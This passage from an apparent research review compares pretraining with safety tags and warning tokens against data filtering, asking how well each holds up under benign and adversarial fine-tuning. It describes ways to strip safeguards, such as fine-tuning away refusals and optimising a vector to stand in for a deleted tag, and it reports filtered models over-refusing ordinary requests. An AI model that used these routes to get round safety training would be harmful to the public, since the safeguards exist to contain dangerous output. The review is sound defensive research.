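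The effect on the link between the desirable tag and desirable text is harder to predict. None of the fine-tuning examples contain the tag, so they neither reinforce the link nor directly contradict it. But the model uses the same weights with and without a tag, so training on untagged text can also change tagged output.

The untagged output should move towards the fine-tuning data, so it could become cleaner if that data is clean. The undesirable mode probably remains, though. Dubiński and colleagues found that cues still triggered some misbehaviour after further training on 10,000 harmless examples.

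The prediction differs for the warning token that Maini and colleagues put inside harmful text, because the token's probability should be only about 5% of the chance that the text is harmful. If the model assigns a 0.1% chance to a mathematics problem being harmful, the token's probability is 0.00005, so training on that problem barely pushes it down. Training on harmful text without warnings would push it down about a thousand times as hard per token. The warning should therefore survive benign fine-tuning much better than adversarial fine-tuning, unless changes elsewhere in the weights damage it indirectly.

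The effect of a weaker warning depends on the decoder. Safe Beam Search only compares the warning probabilities of candidate texts, so its choices would stay the same if fine-tuning cut all of those probabilities to a tenth. With the same cut, a safeguard that stops when the model writes a warning would catch a 60-token harmful passage about 26% of the time, instead of 95%.

### Fine-tuning on school mathematics

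To test the effect of benign fine-tuning, Maini and colleagues trained their instruction-tuned models further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them again on harmful requests. Before this training, every model fulfilled fewer than 2% of the requests. Afterwards, the model with standard pretraining fulfilled 38.8%. One likely reason is that every GSM8K example answers its question, so the data trains the model to comply and never to refuse.

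The table combines the results from several of their comparisons.

| Pretraining data | Warnings | ASR after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | None | 38.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten text | None listed | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | None listed | 25.1% |
| The same, plus refusals and moral lessons | None listed | 20.0% |
| Standard pretraining | Instruction tuning only | about 30% |
| All the data changes | Pretraining and instruction tuning | about 8% |

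Each addition to the pretraining data reduced the damage from fine-tuning. By the researchers' own figures, the refusals lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 8.5 percentage points and the moral lessons by 5.1, yet they credit the moral lessons with the largest gain. With ordinary decoding, fine-tuning raised the safety-pretrained model's ASR from 0.7% to 20.0%. That is about half the increase for standard pretraining, but it is too large to call marginal, which is how the researchers describe the increase for safety-pretrained models.

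The figures after fine-tuning on GSM8K are fairly close to those for the base models, which were 44.1% for standard pretraining and 28.8% for safety pretraining with ordinary decoding. The comparison is loose because the base models were given openings to complete rather than requests. But it fits the researchers' view that instruction tuning adds a thin layer of safe behaviour, and that later training can remove this layer and expose what the model learned in pretraining.

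### How much of the difference comes from the tags?

Maini and colleagues compare the last two rows of the table and conclude that the warnings need to be in the pretraining data. The attack success rate was about 8% with warnings in pretraining and almost four times as high with warnings only in instruction tuning. However, the timing of the warnings was not the only difference between the two models.

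The model with late warnings had standard pretraining, without the rewritten text, refusals or moral lessons. In the other comparison, changing the data roughly halved the ASR, from 38.8% to 20.0%. If the same changes had halved the ASR of the model with late warnings, it would have fallen from 30% to about 15%. Only about a third of the gap between 30% and 8% would then be due to the timing of the warnings. This estimate assumes that the data changes and the warnings work independently, which may be wrong.

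The 8% and 30% figures may also come from different decoders. The 8% figure almost certainly comes from Safe Beam Search, because the safety-pretrained model had an ASR of 20.0% with ordinary decoding. Maini and colleagues don't say which decoder produced the 30% figure. If it was also Safe Beam Search, late warnings reduced the ASR by about a quarter, from 38.8% to 30%, while early warnings reduced it by three-fifths, from 20% to 8%. That would be good evidence that early warnings last better. If the 30% figure comes from ordinary decoding, the comparison mostly shows the benefit of a decoder that uses the warnings.

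The model trained on early warnings was also trained on them just before the mathematics, because its instruction-tuning data included a small fraction (10%) of tagged completions from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety examples. So the experiment compares warnings in both stages with warnings in the later stage only. If another developer built an assistant from the base model, both the instruction tuning and the mathematics would be untagged. The comparison doesn't show whether the effect of warnings in pretraining would last through that training.

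Sam and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GSM8K math problems for one pass through the data, then tested each model with both ordinary sampling and Safe Beam Search. With Safe Beam Search, the safest model had trained with warnings and the other data changes from the start of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the warning, the safest model had started them after 20% of pretraining. The link between the warning and harmful text apparently survived the fine-tuning well enough for Safe Beam Search to use it.

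Sam and colleagues argue that the amount of changed data can't fully explain such differences, because changing more data did not always produce a safer model.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can keep using Safe Beam Search on the customer's fine-tuned model. For a developer who downloads the weights and uses ordinary decoding, Maini and colleagues' best figure is 20.0%.

### Tokens added after pretraining

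Many developers start from a model that has already finished pretraining, so they can only add special tokens later. Korbak and colleagues tried this in 2023 by adding the desirable and undesirable tags to models partway through standard pretraining. To make the change less disruptive, they set each new tag's vector to the average of the existing tokens' vectors, plus a little noise. Alignment and general capability still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of their shorter fine-tuning run and 6% of the longer one.

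The researchers restarted the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training step) at the same time, which may have caused part of the drop. The drop was also temporary, and it concerns how a model gains a tag rather than how it loses one. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their tagged models on the GLUE language tasks, but they measured only how accurately the models classified text. Scoring the misalignment of text that those fine-tuned models wrote with and without the desirable tag would have shown how well the conditioning lasted.

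Maini and colleagues present their result for late warnings as a test of an approach that two other groups had explored using slightly different methods.

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to begin each answer with a token that marks it as a refusal or a response. The model generates this token itself, so users don't have to supply one. The operator can change how often the model refuses by adjusting how probable the refusal token must be before the software writes it.

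The tokens usually matched the answers. When the model wrote the refusal token, a judge model classed 1,019 of 1,048 answers as refusals. When it wrote the response token, the judge classed 277 of 323 as genuine responses. On a separate set of unsafe prompts, the model refused 90.5% of the time normally and 63.5% of the time when the researchers switched the refusal token off. A model that lost the token would therefore probably keep many of its refusals.

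Jain and colleagues didn't fine-tune the model further before taking these measurements, so the results don't show how long it would keep writing the tokens during later fine-tuning. The formula above suggests that training on untagged answers could easily stop it from writing them, because the two tokens together have nearly all of the probability at the start of an answer, and every untagged example would strongly reduce that probability.

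The other method is closer to the warning of Maini and colleagues. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained three open assistants to predict a "red flag" token during harmful answers. They placed the token at a random position in each harmful example and used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_{\text{CE}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}} + \alpha_{\text{rf}}\,D_{\text{after}} + \alpha_{\text{benign}}\,D_{\text{benign}},$$

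where the $\alpha$ values set the weight of each term. The first term trains the model to predict the red flag. The other two penalise changes from the original model, in the text after the flag and in harmless conversations. Unlike the conditional training objective, none of these terms makes a harmful continuation more likely. The company running the model then monitors the flag's probability and blocks an answer if it gets too high.

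Xhonneux and colleagues dealt with fine-tuning by putting the token's training back afterwards. They stored the weight changes that teach the flag in a LoRA module, a small set of additional weights that can be added to a model or removed. If $W_0$ is the original model, $\Delta_{\text{user}}$ the change made by the user's fine-tuning and $\Delta_{\text{flag}}$ the stored module, the repaired model is

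$$W = W_0 + \Delta_{\text{user}} + k\,\Delta_{\text{flag}},$$

where $k$ is the number of times the company applies the module. In a test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the attacker fine-tuned on harmful examples, and the researchers report that the module restored a significant amount of safety. They tried several thresholds for the flag because a lower one catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

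This is evidence that a company can reinstall a late token, but not that the token survives fine-tuning. The method works only if the company keeps control of the model, because someone who runs the weights privately can read a harmful answer whether or not the model flags it. Xhonneux and colleagues exclude that case from their claims.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

No published study appears to have tested adversarial fine-tuning on a model known to have been pretrained with either the 2023 tags or the warning token. There is reason to expect the conditioning to fail, because the model has already learned from the undesirable text and an attacker only has to make the undesirable behaviour appear without its tag. Research on models trained to show an ability only when given a password has found that fine-tuning can often restore the ability without the password.

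Castillo and colleagues' larger model resisted hostile prompts well, but they leave attacks on the weights to other work. They kept the conditioning in use during their own fine-tuning by dividing conversations into labelled segments and adding 140 million tokens of examples with steering to a 396-million-token mixture of conversations and other tasks. Their results therefore don't show how well the labels would work after another developer fine-tuned the model without using them.

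Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest available test in *Beyond Safe Data*. They subjected SafeLM, the public model from the safety pretraining project, to adversarial fine-tuning. The attack success rate rose above 75%, so safer pretraining data was not enough to withstand this attack. But the result may not concern tags, because Li and colleagues attribute SafeLM's pretraining safety to filtering and rewriting, and the model's published description doesn't mention the warning token.

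Li and colleagues also tested their own method, a form of tagging. They divided the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and placed a verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe verdict they added the end-of-document marker, so that the model would learn to stop there. Because the verdicts come after the text, they train the model to check what it has just written.

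Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without the verdicts. After both benign and adversarial fine-tuning, the model with verdicts had a lower attack success rate. This comparison isolates the effect of the verdicts better than the one by Maini and colleagues, because both models learned from the same underlying text. However, Li and colleagues also put verdicts into the instruction-tuning data, including one on the user's request at the start of each answer, so some of the benefit may come from that later stage.

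In a smaller experiment, the researchers invented a set of drugs and health outcomes and counted an answer as harmful if it told the user which drug would cause a given bad outcome. They removed such statements from the pretraining text and trained models with 135 million parameters. After benign fine-tuning, the model without verdicts gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the model with verdicts. Both models did about equally well on safe questions.

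This is the clearest evidence that labels in pretraining can help a model withstand benign fine-tuning, although the artificial world has far simpler rules about harm than real text does. The result is also somewhat surprising if the fine-tuning data contained no verdicts, because the formula above predicts that the model would quickly stop writing them. Either the model kept writing verdicts for longer than the formula predicts, or the verdicts made it safer in a way that doesn't depend on writing them.

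## Is tagged knowledge easier to recover than filtered knowledge?

Fine-tuning can make a model write what it already knows or teach it something new. An attacker only has to change the condition under which a tagged model writes, because it has already trained on the harmful text, but has to supply that text to a filtered model, which has not seen it.

This difference affects what data the attacker needs. Suppose a field has 1,000 facts, and an attacker has text covering 100 of them. Fine-tuning a filtered model on that text can teach it those 100, plus whatever it can work out from them. A tagged model may have learned 800 of the facts in pretraining, and fine-tuning that only weakens the tag's effect could make all 800 available. An attacker who knows the undesirable tag and can put it in the prompt may not need to fine-tune at all.

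### Unfiltered models as a stand-in

A direct test would pretrain one model on tagged text and another on a filtered version of the same corpus, then fine-tune both on harmful material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) and work by Rathi and Radford come close, but they compare filtered models with models trained on the full text without tags.

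An unfiltered model is a fair substitute for a tagged one if tags don't reduce what a model learns from the text they label. That condition is plausible because conditional training gives undesirable segments the same weight as desirable ones. But the knowledge may be harder to recover without the tag. In the web-address experiment of Gao and colleagues, a model always trained with labels scored more than five points below a standard model when tested without them. A tagged model may therefore show less knowledge than an unfiltered one until someone supplies the right tag or fine-tunes it a little. The unfiltered model probably shows how much knowledge a tagged model could have, but not how much effort it takes to recover it.

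Unlearned models, which have been trained further to suppress particular knowledge, can help answer the second question. Like a tagged model, an unlearned model has trained on the material, but something keeps it from using what it learned. Unlearning disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject, while a tag is a cue that the developer taught the model to follow, so a tag is probably easier to get past.

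### Filtering out hazardous biology

In a separate study from the one on Inoculation Midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning about biological weapons. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in itself.

The filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model picked out of 15,231 papers on the hazardous subjects. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

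In a test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share was probably even lower in the training data, where relevant documents are much rarer. Tagging would have let the model keep learning from the harmless documents the list flagged.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the benchmark's questions right, so before testing the models, the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a "cloze" version, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

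| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the cloze version, the filtered models scored at or barely above chance. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The researchers suspect that models learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would help even a model that knows nothing about the subject. The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of the subject, so an attack on a filtered model had only eight or nine points of multiple-choice accuracy to recover.

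O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, including papers that the benchmark's writers had used for their questions. They plot the scores during this attack but don't give exact figures. They conclude that filtering resisted the attack more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after pretraining, which other researchers had usually undone within a few hundred steps.

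The best of those safeguards was circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that retrains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activations. Before any fine-tuning, it lowered multiple-choice scores more than filtering did. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

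This experiment is most relevant to tagged models. The Wikipedia articles weren't about hazardous biology, so they can't have added much knowledge of it to the models. The answers must already have been stored in the model with circuit breaking. A tagged model also stores the answers, and harmless fine-tuning might well expose them in the same way, whereas a filtered model has no comparable knowledge to expose.

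O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when given the abstract, so filtering did not help when the prompt supplied the information. Circuit breaking reduced scores even with the abstract, since it interferes with how a model processes the subject, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text.

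This matters for models that can search the web, though how much depends on the information. As the researchers point out, a person with the same search tool could look it up without the model. They also suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could make use of the weakness by connecting the model to a restricted database for trusted users only.

### Recovery within a few steps

Glarou and Jaggi reached a much less encouraging result for document filtering. They used medicine as the subject to remove, trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned them on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. They counted how many tokens of fine-tuning each model needed before it predicted other PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. If $\theta_n$ is the model after $n$ tokens of fine-tuning, $L$ is its average loss on that text, and $\theta_{\text{raw}}$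 is the unfiltered model, the measure is

$$n^{*} = \min\{\,n : L(\theta_n) \le L(\theta_{\text{raw}})\,\}.$$

The unfiltered model itself needs no fine-tuning, so its $n^{*}$ is zero.

The document filter removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, and it caught 99% of medical documents in a test. Yet the largest document-filtered model caught up with the unfiltered model after 0.10 million tokens, or two or three training steps. If a tagged model knows as much medicine as an unfiltered one, those few steps are document filtering's entire advantage over tagging by this measure.

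They also tested their own method, DETER, which adds active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. Conditional training, by contrast, makes the model better at predicting undesirable text. For comparison, they applied RMU, a common unlearning method, to the finished document-filtered model.

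The table shows how much fine-tuning the models of the two largest sizes needed to catch up. For the 521-million-parameter models, it also shows how much worse each one was than the unfiltered model at predicting the correct answers to medical questions, before fine-tuning and when it caught up on PubMed text.

| Method | Tokens to catch up, 1.03B model | Tokens to catch up, 521M model | Extra loss on medical answers, before | The same, after catching up |
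|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10M | 0.12M | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 0.15M | 0.16M | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Token filtering | 0.23M | 0.18M | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering and suppression | 2.09M | 1.58M | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The largest model recovered about 20 times more slowly after suppression during pretraining than after document filtering alone. Suppression added only about 2% to pretraining compute. But the suppressed model also started with a loss on PubMed text 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 after document filtering, so fine-tuning had a much larger gap to close. Once the 521-million-parameter models had caught up on PubMed text, those trained with suppression and those trained with token filtering were about equally bad at medical questions. When the researchers continued fine-tuning, suppression still limited performance on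 medical questions more than document filtering did, but only about as much as token filtering.

The RMU results show that testing a model only before an attack can be misleading. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model appeared to have as little medical knowledge as the one with suppression. After a few steps of fine-tuning, it was nearly back to the level of ordinary document filtering. A tagged model that appears to lack knowledge without its tag could mislead a tester in the same way, and its underlying model would be fully trained rather than filtered.

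### Why the two studies seem to disagree

O'Brien and colleagues report resistance over 10,000 steps, but Glarou and Jaggi report recovery in two or three steps. They probably disagree mostly because they measured different things.

In the 521-million-parameter model, document filtering raised the loss on PubMed text by only 0.23. Fine-tuning can close a gap that small without teaching the model any medicine. Suppose that 10% of the tokens in a medical paper depend on medical facts, that the filtered model gives the correct token a tenth of the probability the unfiltered model does on these, and that the two models do equally well on the rest. The average gap is then $0.10 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.23$. If fine-tuning teaches the filtered model the layout and phrasing of journal papers, and this lowers its loss on the other 90% of tokens by 0.26, its average loss falls by $0.90 \times 0.26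 \approx 0.23$. It then matches the unfiltered model, which the researchers don't fine-tune, without having learned any new medical facts.

The medical questions support this explanation. When the document-filtered model had caught up on PubMed text, it answered the questions no better than before, and possibly a little worse. It still gave the average token of a correct answer only about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. So the model had recovered its ability to predict medical prose, but apparently not its medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to specific questions throughout, and learning journal style helps little with those.

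The subjects also differ in breadth. The hazardous biology in WMDP-Bio is specialised, so a short list of technical terms is enough to find most documents about it. Medicine is much broader and appears throughout health advice, news and fiction, so a filter that removes nearly every medical document still leaves many medical sentences. A model can learn the basics from those sentences, which leaves it less to learn from the attacker's data.

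Size could matter too. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* had almost seven times as many parameters as the largest one in *DETER* and trained on about 27 times as much text. A small model trained on little medical text is easier for a filtered model to match. Finally, Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fine-tuning settings that recovered each model fastest, so a less carefully tuned attack would have taken longer.

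Neither study settles how a large, modern model would behave. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attack of 10,000 steps isn't very long in absolute terms. Someone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage many more, but O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good data to be harder. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and text about real weapons should be harder to get than this fairly harmless substitute. A tagged model has already learned from such text, so its developer has in effect collected it for the attacker.

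### Removing single tokens

A document filter has trouble with hazardous sentences in otherwise harmless documents, and a model can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained on English documents that occasionally quoted a little French, and users could still get basic French out of it.

Their own method filters token by token, in one of two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it. The 7000-fold slowdown on medical text came from removal in their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters. Document filtering produced about a 30-fold slowdown.

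Undoing this takes an attacker far less compute than repeating pretraining 7000 times, because all of the attacker's data is about medicine.

Rathi and Radford also measured this by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. They compared the results with RMU, which suppresses medical knowledge after a model has trained on it. For the largest models, document filtering required 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as RMU, loss masking 3 times, and removal 13 times.

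Loss masking and removal use the same classifier to find medical tokens, and neither trains the model to predict them. With loss masking, however, the model still reads the tokens as context, and it needed less than a quarter as much fine-tuning to recover as the model trained with removal. It evidently learned something from reading them. A tagged model is also trained to predict the undesirable text it reads, so it should be even easier to recover.

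Glarou and Jaggi found a smaller advantage for token filtering over document filtering, about 2 to 1 at 1.03 billion parameters, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply almost 9 to 1 at 1.8 billion. Model size may explain part of the difference, since the advantage grew with model size in both studies. Glarou and Jaggi also set their document filter to catch nearly everything, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against false alarms and so compared token filtering with a weaker document filter.

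Stricter filtering can remove more of the knowledge a developer wants to keep. Glarou and Jaggi wanted their models to retain biology, but in the largest ones, document filtering raised the loss on answers to biology questions by 0.44, and token filtering raised it by 1.01. A developer who tags medical text instead would probably lose less biology. The choice between tagging and filtering therefore depends partly on whether the developer cares more about preserving related knowledge or preventing attackers from recovering the unwanted knowledge.

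The advantage of filtering also shrinks if the classifier misses a lot of text, because the filtered model then trains on the missed documents just as a tagged model would. In the tagged model's training data, those documents carry the desirable tag, so the model may repeat their contents in normal use.

Tagged facts should be easier to recover than filtered ones, especially specialised facts that an attacker can't easily find elsewhere. The results for unlearning, loss masking and removal all support this, but only indirectly, because the studies did not test tags. The size of the gap is much less certain, and could range from a few training steps for a broad subject and a careless filter to thousands for a narrow subject and a good filter.

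### Skills

A skill is harder to filter than a fact because a model can often assemble it from parts that are harmless on their own. In the supplied-abstract experiment, for example, the filtered models lacked the facts but could still read a technical passage and draw the right answer from it. That ability comes from the whole corpus, so a filter for hazardous biology would not remove it. GPT-2's French also suggests that a model can learn a broad skill from small amounts of data.

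Filtering should work better on a skill that depends on specialised knowledge. Rathi and Radford had their models write free-form answers to common health questions, which requires a model to choose relevant facts and connect them. An AI judge rated the token-filtered models' answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Some were fluent but entirely false, so the models could still write an answer but lacked the medical knowledge to make it useful.

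None of this measures the practical skills that worry developers most, such as planning an experiment or fixing one that has gone wrong. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and that real biological risk may require other abilities, including tool use. A tagged model seems likely to keep more of a hazardous skill than a filtered one, because it has seen worked examples. But the difference is probably smaller than for facts, because a filtered model can rebuild part of the skill from its general abilities once an attacker provides the missing information.

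### Dispositions

For behavioural tendencies, filtering may not help at all. Maini and colleagues trained one model on raw web text and another only on text that their classifiers gave the safest rating. After instruction tuning and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, the filtered model fulfilled 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the raw-text model.

The researchers' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is possible, but the safest text is also a narrower selection of the web, and a model that knows less about the world might be worse at telling which requests are harmful. The difference between the two models is only five percentage points, and Maini and colleagues do not report repeating the pretraining. The result is better evidence that filtering fails to protect a model's refusals than that it harms them.

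Attack success rate is also a poor measure of how dangerous the answers are. A filtered model may agree to help and then give useless instructions because it never learned the relevant facts. So it could have a higher attack success rate than a tagged model and still be less help to a criminal.

O'Brien and colleagues investigated this conflict by attacking two models from the safety pretraining project, one trained on unfiltered data and one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Their judge considered both whether a model tried to comply and whether it succeeded. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. It was substantially more vulnerable when the prompt contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The researchers caution that the findings may not hold for much larger models.

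They suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but fails on tendencies, which require no particular knowledge. A model trained on clean text still learns what an insult is, how people argue and how an assistant follows instructions. A few examples are enough to teach it to combine these into abuse, so removing the abusive documents takes away little that an attacker would need to restore.

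Rathi and Radford trained filtered and unfiltered models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. They think this is because it only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't. That distinction doesn't help with toxic text, which consists mostly of familiar words. Even for medicine, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions, and filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

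A tagged model's dispositions are therefore probably not much easier to corrupt than a filtered model's, because both are easy to corrupt. Tagging could even be better if seeing harmful text helps a model recognise it. But this comparison applies to deliberate attacks and to fine-tuning that erodes refusals. In ordinary use without fine-tuning, Prabhumoye and colleagues' tagged models produced more toxic text than their filtered models when the tag was missing, so a developer who can't rely on the tag still has a reason to filter out abuse.

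## How can safe behaviour be made independent of the tag?

A company that hosts a tagged model can add the desirable tag itself, so its users don't need to know the tag exists. A developer who releases the weights can't ensure that the tag is used, and so has to make the model behave safely without it.

### Inserting the tag for the user

For each request, the company's software adds the desirable tag to the context and sets the probability of the undesirable tag to zero. It also has to break any user-typed tag into ordinary characters, or users could request undesirable text directly. This solves the missing-tag problem for as long as the company runs the model.

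Hostile prompts still raised misalignment scores in the red-teaming experiment of Korbak and colleagues, which had these safeguards in place. The model could write desirable tags in its reply but did not have to. The software could also insert a new desirable tag right after the prompt and before each sentence of the reply, as in training.

The blocked tag can also serve as an alarm, as contributors to online discussions of the 2023 work suggested. A model that has learned to write its own tags assigns the undesirable tag a probability before each sentence, and the software can record that probability before setting it to zero. Safe Beam Search uses a similar signal to choose between candidate texts. A looser toxicity threshold than the strict one used in the 2023 work would make a better alarm, because with the strict one the undesirable tag would start at a probability of about 0.94 and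 could rise little further.

A company that offers fine-tuning could run its classifier over a customer's data and tag every segment before training. Harmless examples would then reinforce the desirable tag, and harmful ones would go under the undesirable tag. Marking all the data as desirable without checking it would be dangerous, because any harmful examples would teach the model to misbehave under that tag.

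None of this protects a model that people can download. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) object to control tokens partly because the model still learns to generate the harmful text, and someone with the weights can work out what the tags do and manipulate them.

### Deleting the undesirable tag before release

In one of those discussions, a reader proposed deleting the undesirable token from the tokenizer and the model's parameters just before release. The model would lose the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, and anyone who wanted the undesirable mode would have to find that embedding again. One of the researchers suggested going further and blocking the corresponding direction in the model's internal activations. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the block would replace each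 activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that points along $v$.

Finding the embedding again is probably cheap. An attacker can freeze the model's weights, collect some undesirable texts $x$ and search for the vector $e$ that makes them most probable when it stands in for the tag:

$$\max_e \sum_x \log \pi_\theta(x \mid e).$$

An embedding in GPT-2 small, whose architecture the 2023 models used, has 768 numbers, compared with 124 million for the whole model. Africa and Holmes used only about a thousand pairs of answers to train a new token's vectors in a frozen model, so this kind of search is practical.

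The attacker may not need the embedding. The model's other weights also store what it learned from undesirable text, and an abusive prompt can still bring that out. When Africa and Holmes deleted their token, an automated search for typed prompts still brought the behaviour back in one of three models. Blocking the direction might not help much either, because the model also infers the quality of a text from its words and may represent that quality along other directions. Deleting the embedding removes an easy way to trigger the behaviour and has almost no downside, but it doesn't make untagged output any cleaner.

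### Ending training on untagged text

Gao and colleagues trained their models with web addresses for the first 90% of the run and without them for the last 10%, which made the models usable without addresses. The second phase continued the same learning-rate schedule, so it did not disrupt training as a new round of fine-tuning might.

With no address in the prompt, the resulting model averaged 56.7 on the ten tasks, one point above standard pretraining. Spreading the same share of unlabelled text throughout training gave nearly as high an average, but a score of 72.5 instead of 75.7 on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions. The labels still worked after the final phase, and the average rose to 57.2 when the researchers put a suitable invented address before each task.

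These labels named sources, but the method may well work for safety tags too. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same average of 56.7, so the labels don't need to mean anything in English. But a safety tag carries much less information than an address, and cruder labels such as "org" helped less.

Ending training with untagged text restores ordinary use, but does not by itself make the model safe when the tag is missing. Gao and colleagues ended training on general web text, and their model was still several times more likely to write something toxic when given no web address than when given Wikipedia's. Without a tag, a model will probably write desirable and undesirable text in the same proportions as the corpus used in the final phase of training.

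A final phase of training on untagged text could make some tagged models worse than they would be without it. If most training sentences carry the desirable tag, a model that can generate tags will usually begin an untagged document with that tag and then write desirable text. Training on untagged text teaches the model to stop adding the tag, and if that text is unfiltered, the model also learns to write undesirable sentences without a tag.

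The obvious solution is to use only clean text in the final phase. If that phase were 10% of training, the 2023 models would need about 332 million tokens. Only about 5% of sentences passed the strict toxicity threshold. That is roughly 166 million tokens if they were of average length, and most would be isolated sentences from longer documents. Whole documents would be easier to use. According to one of the researchers, their filtering comparison kept the best-scoring 25% of documents. These would provide about 830 million tokens, more than enough, though some would contain sentences that failed the stricter test.

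A clean final phase still wouldn't teach the model how to respond to abuse, because clean text contains very little of it. A large amount of untagged text also doesn't guarantee that the model will judge short prompts well. Higuchi and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training sequences, and the models trained with several labels still failed on five-token prompts. They mixed the unlabelled sequences in throughout training, so a final phase might work better. Gao and colleagues did not study how later post-training affects their method.

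### Teaching the default in post-training

Post-training can supply the missing examples. The developer trains the model on untagged conversations, including hostile requests that the assistant handles well, so the model learns to behave safely when the tag is absent and the context is bad. Lee and colleagues used this approach to get refusals without their hazard token.

One way to generate the examples is to let the tagged model write them. The developer samples replies with the desirable tag in the context, then trains the model to produce the same replies without it. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $h$ a prompt, this amounts to minimising

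$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid \text{good}, h)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\big),$$

a measure of how far the untagged replies differ from the tagged ones. But the new default would copy the tag's failures too. Where a hostile prompt overrides the tag, the developer would be training the model on bad replies unless someone removed them first.

Later fine-tuning can undo this kind of training, as fine-tuning on school mathematics did to the instruction-tuned models of Maini and colleagues. Post-training also leaves the harmful knowledge in the weights. Training a new model from scratch on the old one's safe output is more thorough, but it requires a second training run. Rathi and Radford cite a study that did this with a model that had undergone unlearning, and the new model performed as well as one trained only on harmless data.

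### Reading harmful text without learning to write it

Wang and colleagues change what the model learns from harmful text in the first place. Their method is called SLUNG, short for "Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate". A classifier marks each token as high-risk ($l_i = 1$) or low-risk ($l_i = 0$), and the model trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \Big[\mathbf{1}[l_i=1]\, f_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \mathbf{1}[l_i=0]\,\log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big].$$

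Low-risk tokens get the ordinary next-token objective. For high-risk tokens, the developer chooses the objective $f_\theta$. The masked version sets it to zero, so the model gets no training in predicting those tokens. The unlikelihood version uses $\log(1-\pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$, which penalises the model for giving them a high probability. In both versions the high-risk tokens stay in the context, and the model has to understand them to predict the low-risk tokens that follow.

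This method uses no tag that someone could forget to include, and its training data contains the kind of context that causes problems for tagged models. When an abusive sentence comes before a harmless one, the model trains only on writing the harmless one. It should therefore learn to follow abusive text with harmless text.

To test this, Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B, an open model whose pretraining data had been heavily filtered for toxicity, and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training with about 212 million tokens of toxic Reddit documents mixed in. Nearly half of the tokens in those documents were in sentences that the classifier rated clearly harmless. The masked version left out the loss on the rest. The unlikelihood version penalised only the clearly toxic sentences, because penalising doubtful ones made the model slightly worse.

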